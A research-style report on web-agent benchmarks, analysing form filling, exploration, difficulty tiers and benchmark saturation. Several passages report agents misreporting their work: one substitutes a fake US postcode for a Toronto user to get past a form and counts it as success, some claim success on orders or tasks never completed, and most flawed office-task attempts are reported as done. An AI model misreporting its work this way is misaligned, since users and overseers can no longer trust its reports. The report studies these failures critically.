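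A form is mostly a series of single controls, but the agent also has to keep the entries correct and consistent from one page to the next. In *ClawBench*, a benchmark on live websites, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the model Qwen 3.5 requested car insurance quotes for a fictional user on the comparison site Insurify. The agent entered a postcode and chose a 2021 Honda Civic. The user's file did not give the exact version of the car, so the agent selected "I don't know". The date of birth had separate boxes for month, day and year, and the agent's first method of filling them had no effect, so it typed the date instead. It answered about fifteen screens of questions on topics such as the driver's licence, credit and occupation, entered an email address and phone number, and clicked "View my quotes". The whole run took 160 actions over roughly forty screens, and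 a little more than eight minutes.

**Carrying information between pages.** An agent has to find each value, remember it and enter it in the right field. A claims task in *EnvOS* (2026) also requires the agent to calculate how much of an insurance claim to approve. The right amount is the sum claimed minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), or the customer's policy limit if that is lower. The limit is on another page. For a $900 claim with a $150 deductible and a $600 limit, the agent should enter $600. The limit in force at the moment of approval applies, so if it rose to $800 after the agent had read it, the right amount would be $750, and an agent relying on its earlier reading would wrongly approve $600.

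Matching values to fields can be hard even without calculation. In *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention software that reads a CV and records an internship as a full-time job. They tested six models on forms such as loan and job applications, which the models filled in page by page with a "Next" button. The best model produced the right value for 72.7% of fields over whole forms, but no model clicked in the right place more than 1.1% of the time. The models had to give exact coordinates from a screenshot and plan all of a page's actions at once, so they could not correct a misplaced click. Models have probably become better at clicking accurately since, as Gemini 3 Flash later operated 85.4% of the controls in *ComponentBench* from screenshots alone.

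**Validation rules and dependent fields.** A validation rule is a condition that an entry must meet before the form accepts it, for example that the end date falls after the start date. A dependent field appears, or becomes required, only after a particular answer to another question. Because of dependent fields, the agent can't list everything it needs at the start and must recheck the form as it changes.

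Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CLAIRE*, measured the effect on synthetic healthcare forms. A simple program that matched data to the visible labels filled in 78.4% of the expected fields correctly but completed only 15.0% of the forms, because one missing or invalid entry was enough to fail a form. It completed only 51.8% of the dependent fields. Their full system, which had a written description of every field and rule, completed every form. It relied mainly on fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement, and the forms were synthetic, so the perfect score is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar websites. But the results suggest that much of the difficulty of a form comes from not knowing its rules in advance.

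**Handling missing information.** Insurify rejected the first postcode Qwen 3.5 entered, because the user lived in Toronto and the service covers only the United States. The agent then entered 10001, a New York postcode. Zhang and colleagues count this as a successful recovery, and the run passed, but quotes for a driver in New York would be no use to someone in Toronto. The researchers had instructed the agent not to ask the user questions, and to stop if it lacked a required detail that it could not reasonably infer. Stopping was arguably the better outcome, although it would have scored zero.

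*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a task in which the agent could ask the user for missing information. The agent had to submit feedback on a colleague, and the form required an answer about what she could do better. The user hadn't given one, so the agent asked for it and entered the reply word for word. It then submitted the form without asking again, because the user had already given permission. A strict test of autonomy might penalise the agent for requesting the answer, but most people would probably prefer that to invented feedback.

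The agent must also confirm that the website accepted its final submission. Zhang and colleagues report a food-ordering run in which an agent put a Big Mac and a box of McNuggets in the basket, concluded that "Both items are correct" and went to the checkout. It took 161 actions and never placed a valid order. False reports of success can be common. One agent in *WebPageBench* declared every task finished but had completed only 59%.

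*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation hospital and insurance websites in which agents copy details from patient records, complete insurers' forms and attach documents. In some of the harder tasks, a document is missing or invalid, and the agent has to notice this and stop without submitting.

The 135 tasks have an average of about 13 checks each, and the agent must pass every check to complete a task. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on individual checks, at 82.8%, but the best rate for whole tasks was 36.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6. If an agent had an 82.8% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would pass all 13 only about 9% of the time. The actual figure is higher, presumably because failures cluster in certain tasks and some tasks have fewer checks. Even so, an agent that fills in most of a form correctly may rarely submit one that is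 entirely correct.

### Exploring without a known path

Unlike filling in a form, where the website determines the next step, exploration requires the agent to decide where to look, whether a route is worth continuing and when it has found enough.

The 214 tasks in *AssistantBench* (2024) come partly from people who described recent searches that took them at least a few minutes. In one example, the agent needs information from the schedules of nearby gyms. It can look up the gyms on a map and check each one's website for a schedule. The agent doesn't know at the start how many gyms there are, whether they all publish a schedule, or whether a gym missing from the map would change the answer.

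*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) is easier to analyse because all 91 tasks take place in four imitation electronics shops. The shops contain 4,421 real product offers, whose titles and descriptions vary widely, and each shop has its own layout and categories. Some tasks name an exact processor and require the agent to find every offer for it. Others require the agent to interpret the request, for example to find compact keyboards suited to remote work with a laptop, or the cheapest offer for each "mid-tier" model in a series of graphics cards.

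For the graphics cards, the agent first has to decide which models are mid-tier. It then searches each shop for each model, opens promising results to check that they match, and records the lowest price for each model. Each action is simple, but it is difficult to choose which actions to take and remember what the agent has already ruled out.

**Choosing where to look and when to turn back.** Xue and colleagues found that weaker agents relied too much on keyword searches. When asked to find the cheapest large Samsung or LG monitors with a certain type of screen, three agents each put the requirements into one loose query instead of using the site's filters. Operator used filters better and tried more routes, but its runs took up to 44 minutes. Most of the other agents took about as many steps as a person on the tasks they completed, but they tended to commit to one route and get stuck at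 dead ends. Counting steps only on completed tasks can therefore make an agent that never turns back look efficient.

**Comparing sources.** To find the cheapest offer, the agent has to compare prices it saw many pages apart. Peeters and colleagues gave some agents a notepad for storing what they found. With GPT-5.4 reading the accessibility tree, the notepad raised the completion rate on cheapest-product tasks from 54.4% to 63.3%, but lowered it on vague searches from 64.4% to 54.7%. Notes seem to help when the agent is comparing definite figures, and may hurt when it is still working out what the user wants. This interpretation is tentative because each group has so few tasks.

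An agent asked to find every offer must **decide when to stop searching**, because nothing in the shops shows that it has found them all. In searches for specific products, GPT-5.4 with the accessibility tree completed 69.3% of the tasks. On average, 90.4% of the offers it returned were correct, but it found only 79.9% of those it should have found. It was more prone to miss offers than to include wrong ones, which could mean that it often stopped too early or that it overlooked offers on pages it visited.

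An agent can more easily decide when to stop if the question has a single answer that it can recognise, but finding that answer may take far longer. The BrowseComp benchmark uses tasks of this kind, which Peeters and colleagues describe as purposefully difficult and requiring both reasoning and web search.

### How well the types of work match the tiers

If tiers followed the type of work, agents would do best on single controls, worse on forms and worst on exploration. The *WebMall* results partly fit this. In every mode that included the accessibility tree, GPT-5.4 completed all the tasks that involved only adding given products to a basket or checking out. Its best completion rates were 63.3% for cheapest-product searches and 64.4% for vague ones. This agent had more trouble deciding which products to look at than filling in the shipping and billing form, which could well be rated as hard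 if difficulty were measured by number of steps.

The Insurify run was far longer than a task needs to be to qualify as hard, but nearly every screen had one question with a known answer. A long form becomes difficult when values are missing, the fields use unusual controls, or an early mistake affects later pages.

Short tasks can instead be hard because success depends on a single control. Xue and colleagues attribute 57.7% of Operator's errors to filtering and sorting. In one task, Operator had to list used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, with the highest price first, but it failed because it set the range to 2001 to 2012. In another, it had to find flights from London to New York that arrived between 8 and 11 p.m., but it could not set the time slider correctly. Both errors involve setting a value, which many agents also failed to do in *ComponentBench*. Sometimes the agent also has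 to know that a feature exists. To compare two Audi models and hide what they have in common, for example, it must first find the site's comparison tool, which Operator did by searching the page for the word "Compare".

A single control can also determine whether an agent completes a longer task. Zhang and colleagues compared three models that had to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible meeting times. All three understood the task and planned it properly, but the calendar was difficult to operate. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view, entered the times one by one and finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen ways of controlling the calendar through code and then gave up. Gemini 3 Flash got the same error on 125 of its 163 turns and ran out of time. A difficulty tier based on the number of steps or requirements would not show that the calendar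 was the main obstacle.

Step counts describe exploration tasks least well, because the length of the path depends on where the searcher looks first. An annotator who knows a website well may reach an obscure page in four steps, while an agent without that knowledge might need thirty. In another Online-Mind2Web task, solving a chess puzzle, the agent could spend most of its effort choosing the moves and very little making them.

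The tiers in *HealthAdminBench* partly reflect this. In an easy medical equipment order, the agent downloads the documents, faxes them to the supplier and records what it did. In a hard one, it has to recognise that a document is missing or invalid, and stop. The hard task may well take fewer actions, but an agent that followed the usual procedure would fail it.

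## How much does success fall from easy to hard tasks, and why?

On Online-Mind2Web in early 2025, agents completed about two thirds of the easy tasks, a third of the medium ones and a fifth of the hard ones. The benchmark defines its tiers by the number of steps a person needs, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. That explains part of the drop, but success fell more from easy to medium tasks than the extra steps alone would predict.

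### Scores by tier in 2025

Xue and colleagues had people review every run by six agents. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks, and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks published results on the benchmark, lists scores by tier for five of the agents. Operator's easy score comes from Xue and colleagues, and its hard score from TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%*, a blog post by a company that sells web agents. Operator completed 184 tasks in all, which implies a medium score of about 58%.

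| Agent | Easy (83 tasks) | Medium (143 tasks) | Hard (74 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 83.1% | about 58% | 43% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

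The tier scores agree with the benchmark's overall scores. Claude 3.7's tier scores correspond to 75 easy, 70 medium and 24 hard tasks completed. That is 169 of 300, which matches the 56.3% that Xue and colleagues report. The tier scores for the other four agents on Steel.dev's list also match their totals. The averages over all six agents reproduce the drops of 31.6 and 15.4 points, which supports the estimate for Operator.

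The drop from easy to medium tasks is twice as large in points as the drop from medium to hard, but the two are similar in proportion. On average, agents lost 48% of their easy score when they moved to medium tasks, and 45% of their medium score when they moved to hard ones.

These results no longer describe the best agents, which by 2026 scored above 95% in every tier. Navigator n1.5, for example, scored 100%, 96.5% and 96.1% in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. The older results are still useful for studying why tasks are hard, because the agents failed often enough to show a pattern. That pattern does not hold on every benchmark; on WebForge, average success fell further between levels 2 and 3 than between levels 1 and 2.

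The agents also worked under different limits. Xue and colleagues stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps and Claude 3.7 after 50, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. At Operator's rate of 2.6 steps per human step, even the shortest hard task, with 11 reference steps, would take about 29 steps, more than the three open-source agents were allowed. The 25-step limit may therefore explain some of their drop in success on hard tasks. It could also help explain why they looked so efficient on the tasks they completed, since runs that needed more steps could not succeed.

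Claude 3.7 completed six more easy tasks than Operator, but 13 fewer medium tasks and about eight fewer hard ones. Someone with only short tasks might have preferred Claude 3.7. Its 50-step limit and disabled "thinking" mode may have lowered its success on longer tasks. Differences within the hard tier are also uncertain because it has only 74 tasks. For example, Claude 3.5's apparent advantage over the open-source agents in that tier is 11 completed tasks compared with five or six.

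### Do errors simply accumulate?

TinyFish attributes the fall to compounding errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

*P*(*n*) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that has a 95% chance of completing each step will complete 86% of three-step tasks but only 60% of ten-step tasks. A small, constant risk of failure at each step can therefore cause a large fall in the success rate, even if the steps in long tasks are no harder than those in short ones.

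The tier scores allow a rough test of this idea. Suppose that a typical easy task takes four steps, a medium task eight and a hard task 14, which fits the tier limits. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, so *p*⁴ = 0.904, and the success rate per step, *p*, is about 0.975. An eight-step task is like two four-step tasks in a row. The predicted success rate on medium tasks is therefore 0.904², or about 82%, but the actual rate was 49.0%.

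Different assumptions about task length don't explain the gap. For the formula to give 49%, medium tasks would have to be about seven times as long as easy ones. No medium task has more than ten steps, so the average easy task would need fewer than one and a half steps. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. With only 83 easy tasks, Claude 3.7's underlying success rate on them could plausibly be as low as 82%, but the formula would still predict 67% on medium tasks.

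The formula also assumes that every task carries the same risk per step, but some websites are harder to operate than others. Accounting for this variation would raise the predicted success rate further. Suppose Claude 3.7 failed 9.6% of the easy tasks because it could not use those websites at all, and never made a mistake anywhere else. It would then also complete 90.4% of eight-step tasks spread over the same mix of websites, because the extra steps would not cause any more failures.

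More generally, let *q* be the chance of completing four steps on a particular website. The predicted success rate for eight steps is the average of *q*² across websites, which is at least the square of the average *q* and equals it only if *q* is the same on every website. So 82% is the lowest prediction for these lengths, and realistic variation among websites would put it between 82% and 90.4%.

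The next table applies the same calculation to all six agents, assuming no variation among tasks. It predicts each agent's medium score from its easy score, and its hard score from its actual medium score.

| Agent | Medium, predicted from easy | Medium, actual | Hard, predicted from medium | Hard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 82% | 49% | 29% | 32% |
| Operator | 69% | 58% | 39% | 43% |
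| SeeAct | 36% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32% | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| Browser Use | 31% | 27% | 10% | 8% |
| Agent-E | 24% | 27% | 10% | 7% |

The formula overestimates the medium scores of five of the six agents. The error is far larger for Claude 3.7 than for the others, and several of the smaller errors could be due to chance. The formula is more accurate from medium to hard, where it comes within five points for every agent except Claude 3.5. But variation among tasks would raise these predictions too, so the close match may partly come from two errors that cancel out.

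Easy tasks seem to have safer steps than medium and hard tasks, as well as fewer of them. With the assumed task lengths, Claude 3.7's implied risk of failure per step was about 2.5% on easy tasks, 8.5% on medium tasks and 7.7% on hard ones. These figures don't count mistakes that the agent corrected, because they are calculated from the final results.

### What else changes as tasks get longer

A test by Xue and colleagues almost completely separates the effect of the kind of task from that of the number of steps. They built a deliberately naive agent that only wrote one Google query, opened one result and checked whether the answer was there. On a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, it solved nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

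The naive agent followed the same short procedure on every task, so accumulating errors can't explain why its success rate fell on harder tasks. It succeeded when the goal was a page that a search engine could find directly, which was far more common among easy tasks. The real agents had to start from a given website and were told not to use Google, but they would also find it easier to reach an existing page than to produce a result by setting several controls.

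Success falls partly because hard tasks set more conditions. TinyFish's example of an easy task is to browse the Marriott hotel chain's credit cards, which takes a few clicks through the site's menus. Its example of a hard task is to find the red or white wine from Oregon with the highest critics' score that costs less than $40 and goes well with fish or dessert. Each condition in the wine task adds a few steps and a filter that the agent can set incorrectly or forget.

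Most of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filtering and sorting, where it chose wrong options or left some out. Xue and colleagues classed another 19.6% as navigation errors, in which the agent strayed from the route it needed. The rest were incomplete steps (such as filling in a form without submitting it), misunderstandings of the whole task, and rarer problems.

The instructions for the benchmark's model judge set a strict standard for filters. A price filter of $0 to $200 fails if the user asked for $25 to $200, and so does a filter for two or more beds if the user asked for exactly two. People decided the tier scores instead of this judge, but the instructions give an idea of what the researchers counted as success.

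The chance of failure may therefore grow more with the number of conditions in a task than with the number of clicks. For example, an agent that set each filter correctly 85% of the time and made no other mistakes would complete 85% of tasks with one filter and 52% of tasks with four, however many menus it had to open. A jump in the number of filters between easy and medium tasks would produce roughly the pattern in Claude 3.7's scores. This is a hypothesis, because the published breakdown of Operator's errors combines all tiers and does not show whether filter errors become more common in longer tasks.

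**Hard tasks give agents more opportunities to get stuck.** All the agents took more steps on tasks they failed than on tasks they completed. For Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator, failed runs were nearly twice as long. Xue and colleagues attribute the extra steps mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows.

Part of the difference exists because harder tasks are longer and agents fail them more often. With the lengths assumed above, a person would need an average of 7.1 steps for the tasks Claude 3.7 completed and 10.0 for those it failed, a ratio of 1.4. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for Operator and 1.5 for Browser Use. The rest of the difference is probably due to the agents wandering and repeating themselves.

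The extra steps may not have caused those runs to fail. An agent that cannot operate a date picker will keep trying until it gives up or reaches the step limit, so a run can be long because the agent failed early. A higher limit would therefore help only an agent that was still making progress.

Harder tasks can require an agent to remember more. To compare two products, for example, it has to keep the details of the first while it looks at the second. Bai and colleagues found that the model they trained often failed to retain and reuse such information. They changed its instructions so that it wrote an updated set of notes at every step and received them at the next.

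Before training, the notes didn't help. The model completed 26.2% of the test tasks with them and 27.4% with its standard instructions. After training, the version with notes did much better than the version without. So the model had to learn what to write down, and giving an untrained agent a place to keep notes may not help it with long tasks.

### How much the known causes explain

Most benchmarks can't separate these causes, because long tasks also tend to have more conditions and more to remember. In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled specific sources of difficulty in advance and measured how much of the variation in scores these sources explained. The benchmark's 134 cases test personal assistants that work in a browser but can also use files and typed commands. The cases use 22 imitation services and cover ten subject areas.

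Each case can have any of six complexity factors:

- The agent has to coordinate several services.
- The starting data is wrong, inconsistent or incomplete.
- The user leaves part of the goal unstated.
- The agent has to keep stored knowledge up to date.
- Something in the environment changes during the task.
- The agent has to check its result again after such a change.

Long and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each case. Having to coordinate services lowered the average score by 11.6 points out of 100, an unstated goal by 17.4, changes during the task by 17.0, and having to check the result after a change by 20.6, although fewer cases had the last two factors. The effects added up, and among the five best models the average score fell from 83 on cases with none of these factors to 62 on cases with two.

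A step count would miss the difficulty of tasks with an unstated goal. Runs on these tasks looked much like runs on ordinary ones and didn't take much more effort, but the agents followed a sensible procedure for the wrong goal. Coordinating services, by contrast, mainly made the runs longer.

Long and colleagues then calculated how much of the case-to-case variance in each model's scores they could attribute to domain and how much to the six factors. These two explanations overlap because some domains have more complex cases than others. They divided the overlap using Shapley values, which give each explanation its average contribution over the possible orders of adding the two.

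| Models, by overall score | Explained by domain | Explained by complexity factors | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Next 6 | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom 6 | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

For strong models, the factors explained about twice as much of the variance as domain did. Weak models were the exception, and Long and colleagues suggest that these models still lack basic competence in some domains. This interpretation is reasonable, but domain's share for the strongest models is only 9.6%. With ten domains and 134 cases, an ordinary regression would attribute about 7% of the variance to domain even if domain had no effect. Unless the calculation corrects for this, most of the 9.6% could be an artefact.

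The largest number in the table is the share neither explains, 71.8% for the best models. It includes luck, differences between cases that the labels don't record, and factors whose combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop from easy to hard tasks. *LiveClawBench* sets its tiers by the average scores of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5's scores weren't used to set the tiers, but they still fell from 93.4 on the easy cases to 67.7 on the medium ones and 22.0 on the hard ones. Cases that are hard for one model therefore tend to be hard for another, and the six factors probably explain only part of the reason.

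Cases also differ a lot within a tier. Kimi-K2.7-Code, which had the highest overall score, passed 54.3% of the medium cases at least once in three attempts and 21.7% in all three. If its chance of passing were the same on every medium case, passing 54.3% at least once would imply passing only about 1% all three times. Instead, it could do some cases reliably and others not at all. The accumulating-error formula ignores this variation, which appears to be large, at least on this benchmark.

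Across the 17 models, those that repeated themselves more had lower scores (a correlation of −0.58), while those that planned more had higher scores (0.48). Checking results and recovering from errors were also associated with higher scores, though less strongly. These correlations compare whole models, and better models may plan more and repeat themselves less for some other reason. The correlation with repetition is consistent with the repeated actions that Xue and colleagues saw in failed runs.

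### Does practice on easy tasks help with harder ones?

Training experiments can test whether harder tasks need different skills. If medium tasks required abilities that easy tasks never use, an agent trained only on easy tasks should improve little on medium ones. Bai and colleagues ran such experiments with WebGym, which sorts tasks into tiers by the number of facts their rubrics require.

They trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, a fairly small model that works from screenshots. The model attempted tasks on live websites, a model judge decided whether each run succeeded, and training made the actions in successful runs more likely. Failed runs had no effect. Before training, the model completed 26.2% of the 1,167 test tasks, which covered all difficulties and used websites that did not appear in training.

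| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Best overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly medium and hard | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
| Only easy | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |

A further run, trained only on medium tasks, did worse than the run trained only on easy tasks, both overall and on the easy and medium parts of the test. Training on easy tasks therefore prepared the model better for medium tasks on unfamiliar websites than training on medium tasks did, which is good evidence that the two tiers share many of the skills an agent needs.

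Easy tasks may help training because they are more varied, not because each one teaches more than a medium task. Most of WebGym's training tasks are easy, and they cover many more websites than the harder ones do. A model that trains mostly on harder tasks sees the same tasks and sites repeatedly, and in the 2 : 5 : 3 run its test performance began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the details of its training tasks at the expense of general skill. Variety also mattered when the difficulty mix stayed the same. In another experiment, they kept the 2 : 5 : 3 mix but removed half of the subject areas, and the best score dropped from 34.5% to 31.0%.

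The training method may also favour easy tasks. Because the model learns only from its successes, it learns nothing from a hard task it never completes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, call this approach limited and use a method that compares several attempts at the same task, so failures also affect the model. They first showed a smaller model 412 successful runs by a stronger one, then trained it on only about 2,200 tasks filtered from WebGym. It reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. They did not repeat the comparison between tiers, but their result suggests that a capable agent can be trained without a huge supply of easy tasks.

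Including harder tasks in training seemed to help. Training on the random sample led to a significantly higher success rate on medium test tasks than training on easy tasks alone, although the overall difference was only 1.3 points, which could be partly chance. Bai and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on hard test tasks. However, only about 3% of the random sample was hard tasks, so this result is weak evidence about how much an agent could learn from practising them. No run used only hard tasks, and even the mix described as biased towards them was half medium.

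Lowering the step limits in training produced the largest single improvement. Bai and colleagues kept the random sample but cut the limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30. The best overall score rose from 38.2% to 42.9%, and success on hard tasks also improved substantially. They think the lower limits excluded runs that succeeded only after a lot of fruitless exploration, so the model learned from more direct ones.

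## Do the difficulty tiers still separate the best agents?

Online-Mind2Web's difficulty tiers mostly no longer separate the best agents. In early 2025, even the leading agent, Operator, did about half as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. By October 2026, researchers had published results in which agents completed slightly more of the hard tasks than of the medium ones. Longer tests still separate agents, but on at least one of them, much of the separation came from the step limit and the harness.

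### Online-Mind2Web, from 61% to 97%

Other agents quickly passed Operator's overall score of 61.3%, according to Steel.dev's list. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0%, Yutori's Navigator scored 78.7%, and ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 scored 88.2%. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 93.0% and Browser Use's commercial agent had reached 97.0%, which means it failed nine of the 300 tasks. The testers judged these runs in different ways, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

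In November, the top three agents on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* had not changed since April, although the large laboratories had released stronger models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has paused adding new models to its own Online-Mind2Web table and is working on measures of reliability. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites the Mind2Web benchmark for speed, reporting that the model, with an updated harness, finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

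*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores by tier for two fairly recent models. In the CUAWright harness, the model acts only by typing commands into a terminal, a text window for running programs. For a web task, the model writes code that controls the browser, and screenshots are optional. Lu and colleagues compare this with a GPT-5.4 agent, tested by another team, that looks at a screenshot at every step and clicks on coordinates.

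| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (early 2025) | 83.1% | about 58% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots and clicks | 89.9% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, CUAWright | 90.3% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 92.9% | 87.0% | 90.5% |

Operator's score fell 40 points from the easy tier to the hard tier. GPT-5.4's fell 13 points when it worked from screenshots and less than two in CUAWright. The score on the hard tier was higher than on the medium tier by two or three tasks, which could easily be chance, but the tiers no longer show the clear order they had in the 2025 results.

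The new harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 12 points on hard tasks, about six on medium ones and less than one on easy ones. We would expect this pattern if the tiers mainly measure how much clicking a task requires. A short program can do in one command what takes a person many steps, so a task that is long for a person needn't be long for an agent that writes code. The comparison is imperfect, however, because different teams ran the agents, and in CUAWright the agent itself saved the screenshots that the model judge later evaluated.

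The same 300 tasks still separate weaker agents well. In *BrowserForge*, further training raised a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 29.3% to 38.0%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A benchmark that is saturated for the large laboratories' agents can therefore still be useful to developers of small models.

The best scores on other web benchmarks vary widely. In Steel.dev's November lists, they are 99.2% on WebVoyager, 92.4% on GAIA, 74.3% on WebArena, 51.9% on HealthAdminBench and 33.3% on ClawBench, whose tasks are real transactions on live sites. Age doesn't explain the order, since WebArena is older than WebVoyager but has a lower top score.

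### Office work in the browser

The testing company Artificial Analysis found that agents had saturated its tasks before it had a benchmark to release. Its *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each, the agent gets a short brief and has to edit files in a real OneDrive folder through the browser. For example, a spreadsheet might list spending on paper, ink and tape, and the brief might ask for the June total in cell C5. The agent would click on the cell and type 200. A program would then check the saved file for the right number in C5 and for unwanted changes elsewhere.

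The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. They had no accessibility tree or text from inside the documents. Office draws much of its interface as a picture, so they also couldn't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and all had a two-hour limit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are averages with partial credit, which can be high even when many files are slightly faulty, but that is a small problem here. Opus scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks, so it would also do well under an all-or-nothing rule. Its 2% loss is worth about one whole task, so it got roughly half the available points on the other two.

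Both of those tasks require the agent to follow a drawn line. They account for more than 90% of the points that Astra lost and more than 80% of the points that Terra and Sol each lost. On the other 50 tasks, the four models scored between 99.5% and 100%. The order of the leaders therefore depends on two tests of visual perception, which are weak evidence of how well an agent operates a browser.

Artificial Analysis considered several ways to make the tasks harder, including changing a task until a model failed it, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts where agents had made mistakes. None produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. An ambiguous brief or an illegible chart can easily make agents fail, but a careful person would fail too.

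Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. This is a large change from 2025, when Operator's typical mistake was to set a filter wrongly. The remaining errors are mostly misreadings. Values misread from the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

The agents rarely noticed these errors. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) still reported the work as done without naming any limitation. A top agent's report of success is usually right because its work usually is, but the report does almost nothing to help the user find the cases where the work is wrong.

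Running the task again often doesn't help either. For four models, including Terra and the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. Keeping the majority answer from three runs would help if errors were independent, but it wouldn't correct a misreading that recurs every time.

Time and cost still differ widely between agents with similar scores. Artificial Analysis estimates, by dividing the length of a model's output by its speed, that an average task takes Astra 1.5 minutes and Opus 7.8. An attempt in the browser costs $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus. When the models had no browser but could edit the files with code, the top ones scored two to three points higher at half to a third of the cost. On 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, working this way cut the cost by 80% for Terra and 90% for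 GPT-6 Luna. Agents may not need a browser for this kind of work.

The claim in the study's title holds for one company's software and for files the testers supplied. The 52 tasks don't cover the pop-ups, changing stock and unfamiliar controls found on shop or airline sites.

### Building a harder test

Artificial Analysis tried to make individual tasks harder, while Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, made tasks longer and spread them over several websites. Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who installed a program that split their Chrome browsing history into short sessions, each with one purpose. The participants described what they had been trying to do. The researchers kept 696 of the 2,380 sessions after removing those that were vague, infeasible or behind a login.

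Most of these sessions were too short to challenge a strong agent, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into longer tasks, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In one easy task, the agent has to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, check whether a certain Le Creuset pot is available in light green, and find a video on installing part of a dishwasher. In one hard task, it has to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, accommodation and places to eat.

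Only 90 of the 200 tasks came about this way. Jang and colleagues wrote another 30 based on their own needs, and GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80 using human-written tasks as examples. All 80 are in the hard tier, where they make up nearly three quarters of the 109 tasks. The easy and medium tiers are therefore closer to what the participants did online than the hard tier is.

The tier rule in Odysseys resembles Online-Mind2Web's, but its steps are stages of a plan, such as "find the recipe", and each can take many browser actions. An easy task has at most five steps and stays on two or three sites, a medium one has six to eight steps or at least four sites, and a hard one goes beyond both limits. Agents completed almost no task in fewer than 15 actions, so many of the easy tasks would probably count as hard on Online-Mind2Web, where the hard tier starts at 11 actions.

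Each task has 3 to 12 requirements, 6.1 on average, and a model judge checks them one at a time. An agent fully completes a task only if it meets all of them. On 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, this method matched human reviewers' judgments about full completion 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives one verdict on the whole run. One weakness is that a requirement counts as met if any step of the run satisfied it, so an agent that put the right item in the basket and later removed it would pass.

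At launch in April 2026, the best agent, Opus 4.6, fully completed 44.5% of the tasks. The first four rows of the table are from Jang and colleagues, who used screenshots and a limit of 100 steps. The last two are from Lu and colleagues, six months later.

| Agent | All 200 tasks | Easy (45) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5% | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% |
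| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, CUAWright | 77.5% | 95.6% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 88.0% | 93.3% | 89.1% | 85.3% |

In the launch results, the medium tier did the most to separate the agents. Opus completed nearly all the easy tasks, while every agent scored close to zero on the hard ones, which left little room for differences between them. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had the same score on hard tasks, for example, although Sonnet completed nearly four times as many easy ones.

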